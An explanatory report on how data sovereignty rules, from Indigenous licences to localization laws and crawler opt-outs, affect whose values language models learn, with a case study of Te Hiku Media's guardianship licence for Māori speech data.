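# Whose values AI models learn when data sovereignty rules restrict training data

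## How a rule about data can change the values a model expresses

A large language model is a program that writes text based on which words tend to follow which, a pattern it learns from a very large collection of writing called the training corpus. The contents of the corpus affect how the model answers questions such as whether children should obey their parents, whether abortion is ever right, or how far to trust a government. Researchers use "a model's values" to mean the pattern in such answers, which they can study without settling whether the model believes anything.

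A data sovereignty regime is any law, licence or protocol by which a state, people or community controls how others use data from or about it. Indigenous peoples write rules for data about their lands and languages, governments require companies to keep certain records inside the country, and website owners publish signals telling AI developers not to collect their content. All of these rules keep some text, speech or human feedback from developers. A group may want to withhold its data and also want AI systems that understand it, and these aims can conflict. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the aim of making AI systems serve people with differing values, instead of one averaged set of values. A rule that removes a group's words from the training data may hinder this aim, but not necessarily.

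### From writing to answers

A data rule's effect on a model's values starts with who writes the training text. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people, but *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 44.9% of internet content and 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Men, city dwellers and people with more schooling and money are also more likely to have internet access, and many languages have no official writing system.

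Where a community publishes little, other people write about it, so a representational gap (the difference between the group's own views and what a corpus contains of them) usually exists before any data rule applies. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes software, developed with Inuit partners, that finds Indigenous knowledge in research literature. It notes that what exists online is often limited and produced by non-members. The project's collection held 417 public articles and reports on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. If an Inuit community withdrew its own writing, those pages would remain public. The Inuit partners held that data sovereignty includes control over how writers position them, a much broader claim than control over their own files.

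Developers next collect much of the corpus with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. Site owners can object in their terms of service or in a file named robots.txt, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines both as ways of expressing consent. The robots.txt file is only a request, and the crawler's operator can ignore it. Crawlers never reach material that is behind a password, in a community archive, or on a server that is not allowed to send data abroad.

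Developers then filter the data they have, removing duplicates, spam and pages that an automatic classifier rates as poor or offensive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* reviews earlier research on how filtering can change which gender, religious and racial groups remain in a dataset. A group's text can therefore disappear without any sovereignty rule, so anyone who attributes a gap to a rule first has to exclude filtering as the cause.

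In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. Views that appear more often in the text therefore influence the model more. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) describe the result as a statistical prior over human opinions. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) expect that training on more text from a population would make a model represent that population better. They infer this from how training works and offer it as a direction for research.

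A pretrained model can continue a passage, but it doesn't behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers show it example answers and train it to give responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. The feedback pool is the people whose ratings, example answers or chats are used in this stage. Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise. They also present early evidence that this method makes models worse at matching the spread of views in a population. How much each stage shapes the values a model expresses is a separate empirical question. It matters because many of the rules restrict pretraining text, and a developer might in principle use feedback to repair the damage or do new damage.

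Finally, when a user asks a question, its language and wording also shape the answer, as do any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot.

### Who decides, over what, and with what force

The regimes fall into three families.

| Family | Who decides | What data | What gives the rule force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous data governance | A people, through its own institutions | Data from, about or affecting the people, including its language | Protocols, research agreements, physical custody; seldom a statute |
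| Data localization | A state | Classes of data that a law names, often personal data | Regulators, fines, blocked transfers |
| Consent by communities and site owners | A licensing community, a site owner, or a platform acting for its users | The recordings, texts or pages that the decider holds | Contract and copyright law; voluntary compliance by crawler operators |

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. In *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples defines Indigenous data as any information, in any format, that comes from Indigenous peoples, concerns them or may affect them. This definition includes an elder's recorded story as well as a missionary's diary or an anthropologist's thesis about Indigenous people.

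The best-known international statement on Indigenous data is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous data should bring collective benefit, Indigenous peoples should have authority to control it, and those who work with it should act responsibly and ethically. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) treats the principles as a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own local rules wherever these exist.

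OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, is older and narrower. It began in 1998 in the steering committee of a Canadian health survey. Under its principles, First Nations own their information collectively, control how anyone gathers or uses it, can access it wherever it is kept, and assert their ownership by physically holding it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* reserves the principles for First Nations. It says they were needed because no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its information.

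Free, prior and informed consent is a collective decision that a people makes through its own customary process, without pressure, before a project begins and knowing the relevant facts. *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)*, guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adds that a people may withhold or withdraw consent at any point. Withdrawal is hard to honor in machine learning because a developer can easily delete a recording from a corpus but has no comparably simple way to remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

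Enforcement is the weak point of this family. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples notes that many states have yet to write free, prior and informed consent into national law. In July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP, 2026) was still asking states and technology companies to obtain this consent for AI, and asking the UN for guidance. A United Nations (2026) text from September called for consent throughout a system's life, including when it is later revised.

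Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country, or limit sending it abroad, and regulators can punish those who break them. The state decides where the data may go and need not ask the people who produced it. The effect on training depends on where a developer works. A localization law can keep chat logs and ratings out of a foreign company's feedback pool while leaving them available to a domestic company.

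Community licences and site owners' opt-outs are decided closer to the people who produce the data, though often less close than the word "consent" suggests. A community licence lets a community set who may use its data, for what purpose and with what return. An opt-out is cruder and only signals, usually through a line in robots.txt, that a site's content may not be used for AI training. The person who set the signal may be neither the writer nor the site owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) calls this "delegated consent" and traces about three quarters of the opt-outs on its Czech and Slovak lists to one platform's default. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports interviews with people whose online work is used to train models without their agreement. One of them, a moderator on a platform whose content is used to train language models, saw only two choices, which were to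 leave the community or let developers have the data.

Indigenous organisations also write licences, so these families of rules overlap, but their differences still matter for the values a model learns. A collective decision can remove a whole community's text at once, including text from members who would have shared theirs. Separate decisions by many writers or sites remove text unevenly, which can distort what remains.

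### A worked example of withdrawal

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents about some community. Members wrote 300 of them, and 70% of those endorse a certain norm, say that adult children should live with their parents. Outsiders wrote the other 700, and 20% of those endorse it. The overall rate of endorsement is a weighted average:

$$E = w\,p_m + (1-w)\,p_o$$

Here $w$ is the members' share of the documents, and $p_m$ and $p_o$ are the rates of endorsement in members' and outsiders' documents. At the start, $E = 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.35$.

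Now members withdraw 240 documents, 192 (80%) of which endorse the norm. Members had 210 endorsing documents, so 18 of their remaining 60 documents endorse it. The corpus has shrunk to 760 documents, and the members' share of it to 7.9%. Overall endorsement is $(18 + 140)/760$, or 20.8%. The table adds an intermediate case, in which members withdraw 240 documents regardless of content.

| | Before | 240 withdrawn at random | 240 withdrawn, 80% endorsing |
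|---|---|---|---|
| Members' share of documents | 30% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Endorsement among members' documents | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Endorsement overall | 35% | 23.9% | 20.8% |

Endorsement falls by 14 points for two reasons. About 11 points come from the increase in outsiders' share of the corpus from 70% to 92%, which happened without anyone writing new documents. The outsiders' documents have become replacement text, meaning text by outsiders, states or machines that makes up a larger share once a group's own text is missing. The remaining three points come from selective withdrawal, the removal of data by people whose views or data quality differ from those of the people who remain.

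Selective withdrawal changes the overall figure by only three points, but it reverses the majority opinion in what members themselves wrote. A clear majority of their writing supported the norm before the withdrawal, but only a minority did afterwards.

The remaining documents may instead come disproportionately from the norm's supporters. In this example, that could not offset the loss of documents, because even if all 60 that remained endorsed the norm, the overall endorsement rate would reach only 26.3%.

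A community may still reasonably choose to withdraw its text. The corpus misdescribed the community from the start, showing 35% endorsement against the members' own 70%, because outsiders had written most of it. If the community had the authority that the UN definition implies, over data about it as well as data from it, it could remove the outsiders' documents instead, and the rate would rise to 70%. Rules that cover only a group's own text let it withdraw that text but not remove what others write about it.

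A real model's answers can differ from such averages for several reasons. Developers repeat some sources in the training data and leave others out. The model also learns which opinions go with which kinds of text, so it may draw on outsiders' writing when a question is phrased like an encyclopedia and on members' writing when the same question is in the community's own idiom. It also carries over patterns from other places. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well, and they warn against estimating such a match from corpus size alone. Although the model handles Chinese well, it did not match Chinese opinion especially closely. Post-training may then replace the opinions learned in pretraining with a careful answer that takes no side. The arithmetic shows which way a rule pushes the corpus, but researchers still need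 to measure how much it changes the model's answers.

### Three things a pluralistic model might do

Whether withdrawing data matters depends on what the model is for. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims that people often confuse because all are called pluralism, and each needs different data.

An Overton-pluralistic model should present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political scientists' term for the ideas a public considers acceptable. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all answers that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them, or with which significant parts of the population would agree. To build such a model, a developer could survey people, cluster their answers and poll again on which clusters count as reasonable. Once a view counts as reasonable, its frequency hardly matters.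 In the invented example, 158 endorsing documents survive, so a model could still mention the norm. It might lose the members' own reasons for the norm, since only 18 of those documents come from members. Someone also has to decide how much evidence or agreement is enough, and setting the threshold too low gives fringe claims false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with community-specific ones.

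Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully take on a perspective when asked. Its answer to question $x$, given an attribute $a$ such as a culture or a school of thought, must follow from $a$. This requires text or ratings labeled by source, and preferably judges from the group to check the result. Selective withdrawal harms this kind of pluralism most, because a request to answer as a member would now rest on 60 documents in which the majority position has flipped. Even with ample data, steering by a broad attribute can reduce a varied group to a stereotype. The labels are also sensitive, since a community that objects to outsiders holding its texts may object at least as much to their holding a list of which texts came from whom.

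Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. Developers need a survey or census of that population as the target, as well as training text. If the original documents reflected members' views, the target for the example's community is 70%, and a model that followed the depleted corpus would miss it by 49 points, up from 35. Choosing the population is the hard part. If the target is a whole country and the community makes up 1% of it, a perfectly calibrated model will hardly ever express the community's view. This is one reason to check which kind of pluralism a claim about pluralistic alignment refers to.

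### How researchers measure a model's values

Most studies borrow a questionnaire. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, politics, family and morals in seven waves since 1981. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Researchers put the same questions to a model and compare. Liu and colleagues used 144 of them and asked each model to state what percentage it would give to every answer option. They scored the match with a country as

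$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $N_q$ the number of options for question $q$, and $WD_q$ the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to shift the model's percentages along the answer scale to turn them into the country's. If everyone in a country picks the first of four options and the model puts everything on the second, the distance is 1 and the score for that question is 0.67. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 against the United States and 0.786 against Egypt, close to the top and bottom of its range.

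A gap of that size might come from how the survey presents its questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. The 14-point fall in the invented example is similar in size.

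Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, quantified this worry. For each model and question, they added the spread in answers across repeated runs to the spread across 30 rewordings, then divided by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that chance and wording changed a model's answers more than the models differed from one another. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of world cultures, about the distance between actual countries. A high ratio may partly mean that the twelve models resemble each other, since the denominator measures the differences among them. Across all the rewordings, every model they could place was in the self-expression half of the map, near Western countries. Such surveys can support a claim that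 models lean Western, but they give little support to a claim that one model is closer to Poland than to Spain.

Researchers disagree about whether asking a model questions in a country's own language brings its answers closer to opinion in that country. Liu and colleagues found that it did in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions and found that language alone moved three of the four slightly away from the human answers. This may be because Liu's team asked for a full set of percentages, while Wedgwood's asked for an answer. Asking for percentages comes close to asking for a forecast of what people think, and three of the four models in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests did best when explicitly asked to predict how someone from the country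 would respond. A model may be able to predict what Egyptians think without reflecting those views when it answers an Egyptian user.

Open-ended questions avoid the fixed options and look more like real use, but the answers are harder to score and often take neither side. *GYROval* (2026) cites one spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. The same paper reports conflicting findings on whether free text strengthens cultural differences or leaves them about the same. It also describes evidence that models answer consistently when a question is plainly about values but less so on everyday requests, as if the wording of the values questions had cued a socially desirable reply. The everyday requests matter more to anyone concerned with what users see.

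Country is also a crude way to group people by their values. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people, and agreement also varied with religion and occupation. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as all 15 social characteristics together, and combining them with country explained considerably more than either alone. They chose the European survey partly because models have probably memorised the World Values Survey and much of the published work on it. The newer models in the sample also differed in consistency. Over 20 repetitions, DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time to only 15% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6.

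The groups that data sovereignty rules most concern may have no values survey to compare a model's answers with. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that at least 15% of a country's population speak as their first, a threshold that excludes most Indigenous languages. National statistics often lack this information too. Norway does not break its figures down by ethnicity, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reports, partly because such data was misused in the past, and the Sámi do not control the data researchers have collected on their identity and language. In Canada, Inuit organisations run the National Inuit Health Survey themselves, from planning to publication. A community that wanted to measure how far a model's answers differ from its own views would need a similar survey of values. Its members' responses would also be Indigenous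 data, which they could share with a developer or withhold.

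## Māori speech and text under a guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, holds thousands of hours of recorded Māori speech. It has used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and kept them from outside developers, some of whom trained on Māori anyway. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (Pam, 2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that 4.3% of the country's population speaks te reo Māori (the Māori language) fluently and about 30% can speak more than a few words or phrases. With so many learners and so few fluent speakers, a machine that speaks or writes Māori could considerably influence what people take to be correct.

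### An archive and a ten-day recording drive

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five iwi (tribes): Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), describes a 2013 meeting at which elders and other native speakers decided to digitise the archive. About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, so cassettes in Kaitaia were of little use to them. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku avoided the big video platforms because their terms require users to sign over certain rights. It built its own platform instead, which holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century.

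Transcribing all this by hand was slow, and a speech recognition program needs many recordings paired with the correct text before it can help. Te Hiku first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud. It soon needed far more speech, including from children and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labeled speech. Their licence allows Te Hiku to use the recordings only in ways that benefit Māori.

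According to Lee, the resulting program is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024) that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words against a correct transcript. Te Hiku measured it on a test set it made itself, so the figure can't be used to rank its program against anyone else's.

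Te Hiku refuses outsiders in large part because of who would benefit. ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* reports that a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings soon after the first version of the Kōrero Māori app. Te Hiku regarded the request as data theft. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, compares data to land, which Māori have already lost once. Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, expects that companies with access would sell products made from Māori knowledge back to Māori.

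Te Hiku argues that giving the recordings away to everyone would not address this worry, because large companies have the resources to exploit a free dataset and most Māori do not. An advocate of open data could call this one-sided, since Te Hiku relies on free software from others, including a speech toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. However, Nvidia sells the processors that Te Hiku uses to run the toolkit.

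### What the licence permits, forbids and can enforce

Under the Kaitiakitanga (roughly, "guardianship") licence, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of recordings rather than their owner. It manages them by tikanga (Māori custom) and returns any benefit to the source of the data. It will not release Māori data openly, but people may ask for access, and Te Hiku decides by tikanga. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media, 2023) states that Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and those who support them.

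The licence has a separate version for each tool. The tools use speech models from Papa Reo, a language technology project funded by the government since a successful application in 2019. Other programs reach these models through an API, an interface that takes in audio and returns text.

| Tool | Main restriction | Guardian of a user's data |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori corpora | Whoever submitted the data |
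| Kaituhi, a transcription service | No building of Māori datasets or language models | Whoever uploaded the data |
| Rongo, a pronunciation app | Te Hiku may use shared recordings only for purposes that fit the licence and the revival of Māori | The user, until they choose to share a recording; then Te Hiku |

Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, writes that the API licence bans any use that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles, and that everyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* opens the tools to those whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* closes a loophole that would let a company run Māori broadcasts through the transcription service and train a rival model on the output.

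A signed agreement lets Te Hiku pursue a customer that breaks the terms, but it doesn't bind a company that collects Māori audio from the web without signing. Phrases such as "consistent with tikanga" could also be hard to argue before a foreign court. Te Hiku's strongest protection is keeping unreleased recordings on its own systems, much as the First Nations principle of possession recommends, though anything it has broadcast is easier to take.

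A New Zealand government lab has nonetheless made the licence its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Groups collecting African-language data have written licences based on similar ideas.

Papa Reo's recent work includes a partnership of the kind the licence favours. In August 2025, the University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* announced a pronunciation tutor that the university is developing with Te Hiku. The developers plan to train it on existing recordings, such as the archives of iwi radio stations, according to RNZ's *University building AI tool to help te reo Māori learners*. Te Hiku's published speech recognition accuracy has not changed, and the IEEE Spectrum article of May 2026 still gave 92% and 82%.

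### How a better score hid a lost dialect

In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, saying "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), but everyone spells the word with *wh*. Te Hiku's program had always transcribed such words correctly. Then the team trained a new version to fix a different fault, the loss of text whenever a second person began to speak. The new version had a lower overall error rate, but it sometimes wrote northern words as they sounded, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish.

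The team suspected that 930 hours of English recordings added to the training data had caused the problem. English has many words like "happy", in which the letter *h* spells the sound *h*, and these may have weakened what the model had learned about northern Māori. The language specialists refused to release this version. They would tolerate another new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word left a grammatical sentence. But Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, and a program that could not transcribe how their speakers talk was unacceptable, whatever its average score. The team added about 90 hours of more regionally varied speech from the Kōrero Māori collection and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. After that, the program worked well enough to release.

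Te Hiku's developers guessed at the cause and applied the two remedies together, so this was not a controlled experiment. But it is a concrete case in which adding majority-language data improved the average result and made results worse for a minority variety. A company with no northern speaker on its staff would probably have released the faulty version. The same could happen to a group's opinions in a model that developers judge by average scores, though nobody at Te Hiku was testing for that.

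### What outside developers did anyway

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The Māori audio was 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their ten days.

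Te Hiku's staff objected publicly. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, contrasted the near silence about Whisper with the outcry over image generators that copied artists' work. Their central questions, quoted by Willison (2023) in *8th February 2023*, were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from that data and release the result to the world. In another passage, reproduced in Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, they based their objection on self-determination, arguing that foreign companies should not make key decisions that affect Māori communities, even when the product is useful.

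In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell asked OpenAI to consult Māori and retrain Whisper without the language. The first reply noted that the request was on the page for an English-only version and pointed to the multilingual one. Retraining would have been only a partial remedy, since OpenAI had published Whisper for anyone to download and could not recall the copies.

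University of Waikato researchers looked for models that Māori could run themselves. Their undated report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, covers models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1, mostly small enough for ordinary graphics cards on the university's Hamilton campus. Good Māori text was scarce, and the Māori part of a widely used web corpus was poor and often mislabeled, so the researchers drew on Wikipedia, government documents, university theses, parliamentary debates, old newspapers and the Māori Bible. They created question-and-answer examples by running an English set through Google Translate, but a native speaker judged its Māori to be poor.

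Most of the text models did badly. One trained only on English could not write macrons, the bars that mark long vowels, and produced "tngata" for *tāngata* (people). A version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained further wrote that the governments of India and Asia made the Treaty of Waitangi. The researchers also gave models a document to consult. When Llama 3.1 was given an article and asked what a *korowai* (a cloak) is for, it answered in Māori that it is a chocolate. NeMo, a somewhat larger model, gave reasonable answers.

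Whisper was the exception, because its largest version transcribed Māori so well that the researchers saw no need to train it further. It also processed a television programme of over 24 minutes faster than real time. OpenAI had built Whisper without asking, yet it was the best transcription model tried by the people most worried about who controls Māori speech technology.

The report's summary gives Whisper's accuracy on Māori speech as 96%, but the researchers describe no such measurement. The nearest figure in their results is Whisper's 96% confidence that one clip was in Māori. The summary also warns of "ChatGPT reo", Māori that is well formed but culturally inauthentic. That description may be fair, but the researchers did not test ChatGPT. The poor results come from small models that a university could run locally up to 2024, so they reveal very little about the large commercial chatbots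 people use in 2026.

### Whose Māori the models learned

The IEEE Spectrum article describes ChatGPT as fluent in the standardized Māori of schools and national television. This is a journalist's observation, not a test across dialects, but it is consistent with the kind of Māori that is easy to collect. By one count, public broadcasters supply 6.8% of Māori web pages, and the Waikato researchers' list of sources is almost entirely formal, with material such as parliamentary speeches and theses that differs from how families talk at home. Te Hiku's archive has a lot of this everyday speech because its radio hosts spent years interviewing elders about whatever they wanted to discuss.

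Dialect matters to Te Hiku partly because of learners. Jones told NIRS News, in *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, that a language changes naturally but also under pressure to assimilate, and that Te Hiku wants to remove the influence of English from how Māori sounds. A chatbot's standard Māori may be correct and still displace the way a learner's grandparents spoke.

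The Waikato researchers' sample answers also suggest how much these models had learned from writing about Māori. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, either as released or after further training only in English, could partly interpret questions in Māori but answered in English, in the style of an encyclopedia. When asked about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement centred on Waikato, Mistral named Tāwhiao as its founder in 1858. Tāwhiao was the second king, after Pōtatau Te Wherowhero. A small Gemma model, after further training on material that included Wikipedia entries, described Māori as "a race of people exclusively confined to the land of New Zealand". A Māori speaker would be unlikely to introduce their own people that way. These are single answers from old and small models, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

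Machine translation adds text that nobody wrote in Māori. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish this text from authentic Māori, with about 98% accuracy. Such a filter could help keep machine translations out of a corpus. But their examples contrast a traditional greeting with an instruction about an algorithm, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the subject as much as the language. It also tended to label short sentences as translations.

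Local speech models offer an alternative to one standard voice. Te Hiku's synthetic voice is distinctly northern, and University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* raised the question of what happens if the Waikato or Maniapoto tribes want their own. The university announced one in *A voice for the future* (2025). Kingsley Eng, a master's student, built it under the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan. It needed only about 10 hours of recordings from one expert speaker, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). Its makers tuned the pronunciation to what Keegan calls the "Māori ear" and intend the model as a template for other iwi.

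The voice seemed close to public release in February 2026, but by May Keegan had decided against releasing it. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), another repost of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports discussions with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which the speaker, Katipa, belongs. Keegan thinks guardianship should rest with them, not the university. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing power, which leaves open who pays after that.

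Google took a simpler approach in July 2026, when it added AI pronunciation of Māori place names to Google Maps. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Maori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) notes that the feature has one generic voice. Millions of drivers may hear it before anyone outside Waikato hears Katipa's. A Māori-language statement in the same article welcomes the feature as an important step towards making the language part of everyday life.

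### What copyright and the Treaty protect

Copyright only partly settles Te Hiku's question about rights. It protects a particular recording or text for a limited time, and generally belongs to whoever made or commissioned the work. Te Hiku can object if someone copies its programmes, but nobody can use copyright to claim the Māori language, the sound of a dialect or an old story with no known author. An elder recorded on tape often doesn't own the copyright in the recording, and a broadcaster that does could license it for AI training without asking any iwi.

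The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, considered such gaps when it heard the Wai 262 claim. Its 2011 report recommended a commission to judge contested uses of Māori knowledge case by case. The commission would also keep a register of guardians so that it could notify companies and guardians when someone used a protected work. The University of Waikato's guidelines on intellectual property (2024) still called for reform to carry out the Tribunal's recommendations.

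The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, upholds Māori authority over taonga, or treasured things. New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a taonga, and Kukutai writes that people increasingly see data as one too. But the Treaty's obligations fall on the Crown, and OpenAI is not a party to it. Courts give effect to the Treaty mainly through statutes that mention it. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. Kukutai concludes that the best defence against misuse may be Māori communities themselves.

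Recent politics has not changed this much. Taiuru (2025) pointed out in *AI and data governance* that the government's AI strategy mentioned neither the Treaty nor Māori data sovereignty principles. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of iwi leaders concerned with data, published its own AI framework and urged government agencies to adopt it. Its lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, told RNZ that the aim was "really not about restriction" (*Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). Tukaki (2026) reported in *AI ON OUR TERMS* that the Labour Party, before the 2026 election, promised an Office of AI and protections for artists and creators. Those protections would more obviously help a Māori songwriter than a tribe trying to protect its dialect.

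### Whether refusal leaves outsiders to define the language

Te Hiku's refusal could seem self-defeating to someone who wants AI to serve Māori speakers well, because companies will train on whatever Māori they can find even if a community withholds its best recordings. The quantities partly support this argument. Even if 930 of Te Hiku's 5,000 training hours are English, the rest is about three times the Māori audio in Whisper's training data and includes many native speakers. Whisper would probably recognise northern speech better if OpenAI had trained it on those hours.

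Training a general model on Te Hiku's archive would not make it represent Māori in general, because the archive leans towards northern speech and the model might acquire two dominant varieties where it had one. It is also unclear how much Te Hiku's refusal to share the archive has worsened general models. The Waikato researchers found that Whisper performed very well without it, but they did not compare accuracy across dialects. Neither they nor Te Hiku's engineers tested what views a model expresses on family, religion or authority, so the claim that withholding speech has made models express values that are less Māori is an inference from the training data.

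The Waikato researchers see a model's fluency in Māori as a problem when Māori have no authority over it. They describe proficient outside models as "a critical loss of sovereignty over the very language" that carries Māori identity and custom. If they are right, improving Whisper would make the problem worse, because learners would have more reason to trust it and less reason to ask a speaker, and a foreign company would end up deciding what counts as good Māori.

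So the two sides disagree about what the damage is. More data can reduce mistakes in a model's Māori without restoring speakers' power to decide what counts as a mistake. The "haka mua" fault appeared even though Te Hiku's training data already included northern speech. A group of speakers protected the dialect because they noticed the fault and could stop the release. A company that bought the archive would get the recordings without those people, unless it also hired them and let them block a release.

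A guardian's authority over Māori data doesn't correct a chatbot's errors, though. A Māori teenager who asks a chatbot about the Kīngitanga and gets the wrong founder is harmed by poor training data, and may have had no part in the decision to withhold anything. Te Hiku's own tools offer some of what such users need, but it has a small staff and builds speech technology, while chatbots answer questions on any subject. Partnerships like the one with the University of Auckland reduce the conflict because the guardian stays involved while the developer trains the model.

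The right to refuse also doesn't depend on whether this forecast is correct. A people may reasonably accept a worse chatbot in order to decide who uses its elders' voices, just as a family may refuse to sell land to a developer who would build something useful on it. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, makes a similar comparison with land in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026). Craig expects companies to sell Māori their own knowledge and genealogy back, in which case a more accurate model would also be easier to sell.

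### Who may speak for Māori

All this assumes that somebody can consent or refuse on behalf of Māori, a word that covers many peoples. Te Hiku answers to five of the many iwi. Its authority over its own archive is fairly clear, because elders of the region decided in 2013 what to do with it and the volunteers knew the terms. Its authority over the 1,381 hours of recordings in Whisper's training data is much less clear, because they may include speakers from any iwi and learners who belong to none. Te Hiku can object as one affected group, but it could not have given OpenAI consent on behalf of the rest.

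Karaitiana Taiuru goes further and doubts that decisions should be made about "Māori data" as a single unit, because Māori before colonisation identified with their whānau (families), hapū (groups of families within a tribe) and iwi. Taiuru has proposed five alternative licences, based on Te Hiku's but built around traditional law and social structure. In another post, Taiuru questions Te Hiku's account of the American translation company and argues that Māori have been among the worst offenders in commercialising the language. The examples include a dictionary that charges its users, and Māori who coined terms for phones and printers but did not share them. Taiuru complains that people protest only when an outsider threatens a Māori business.

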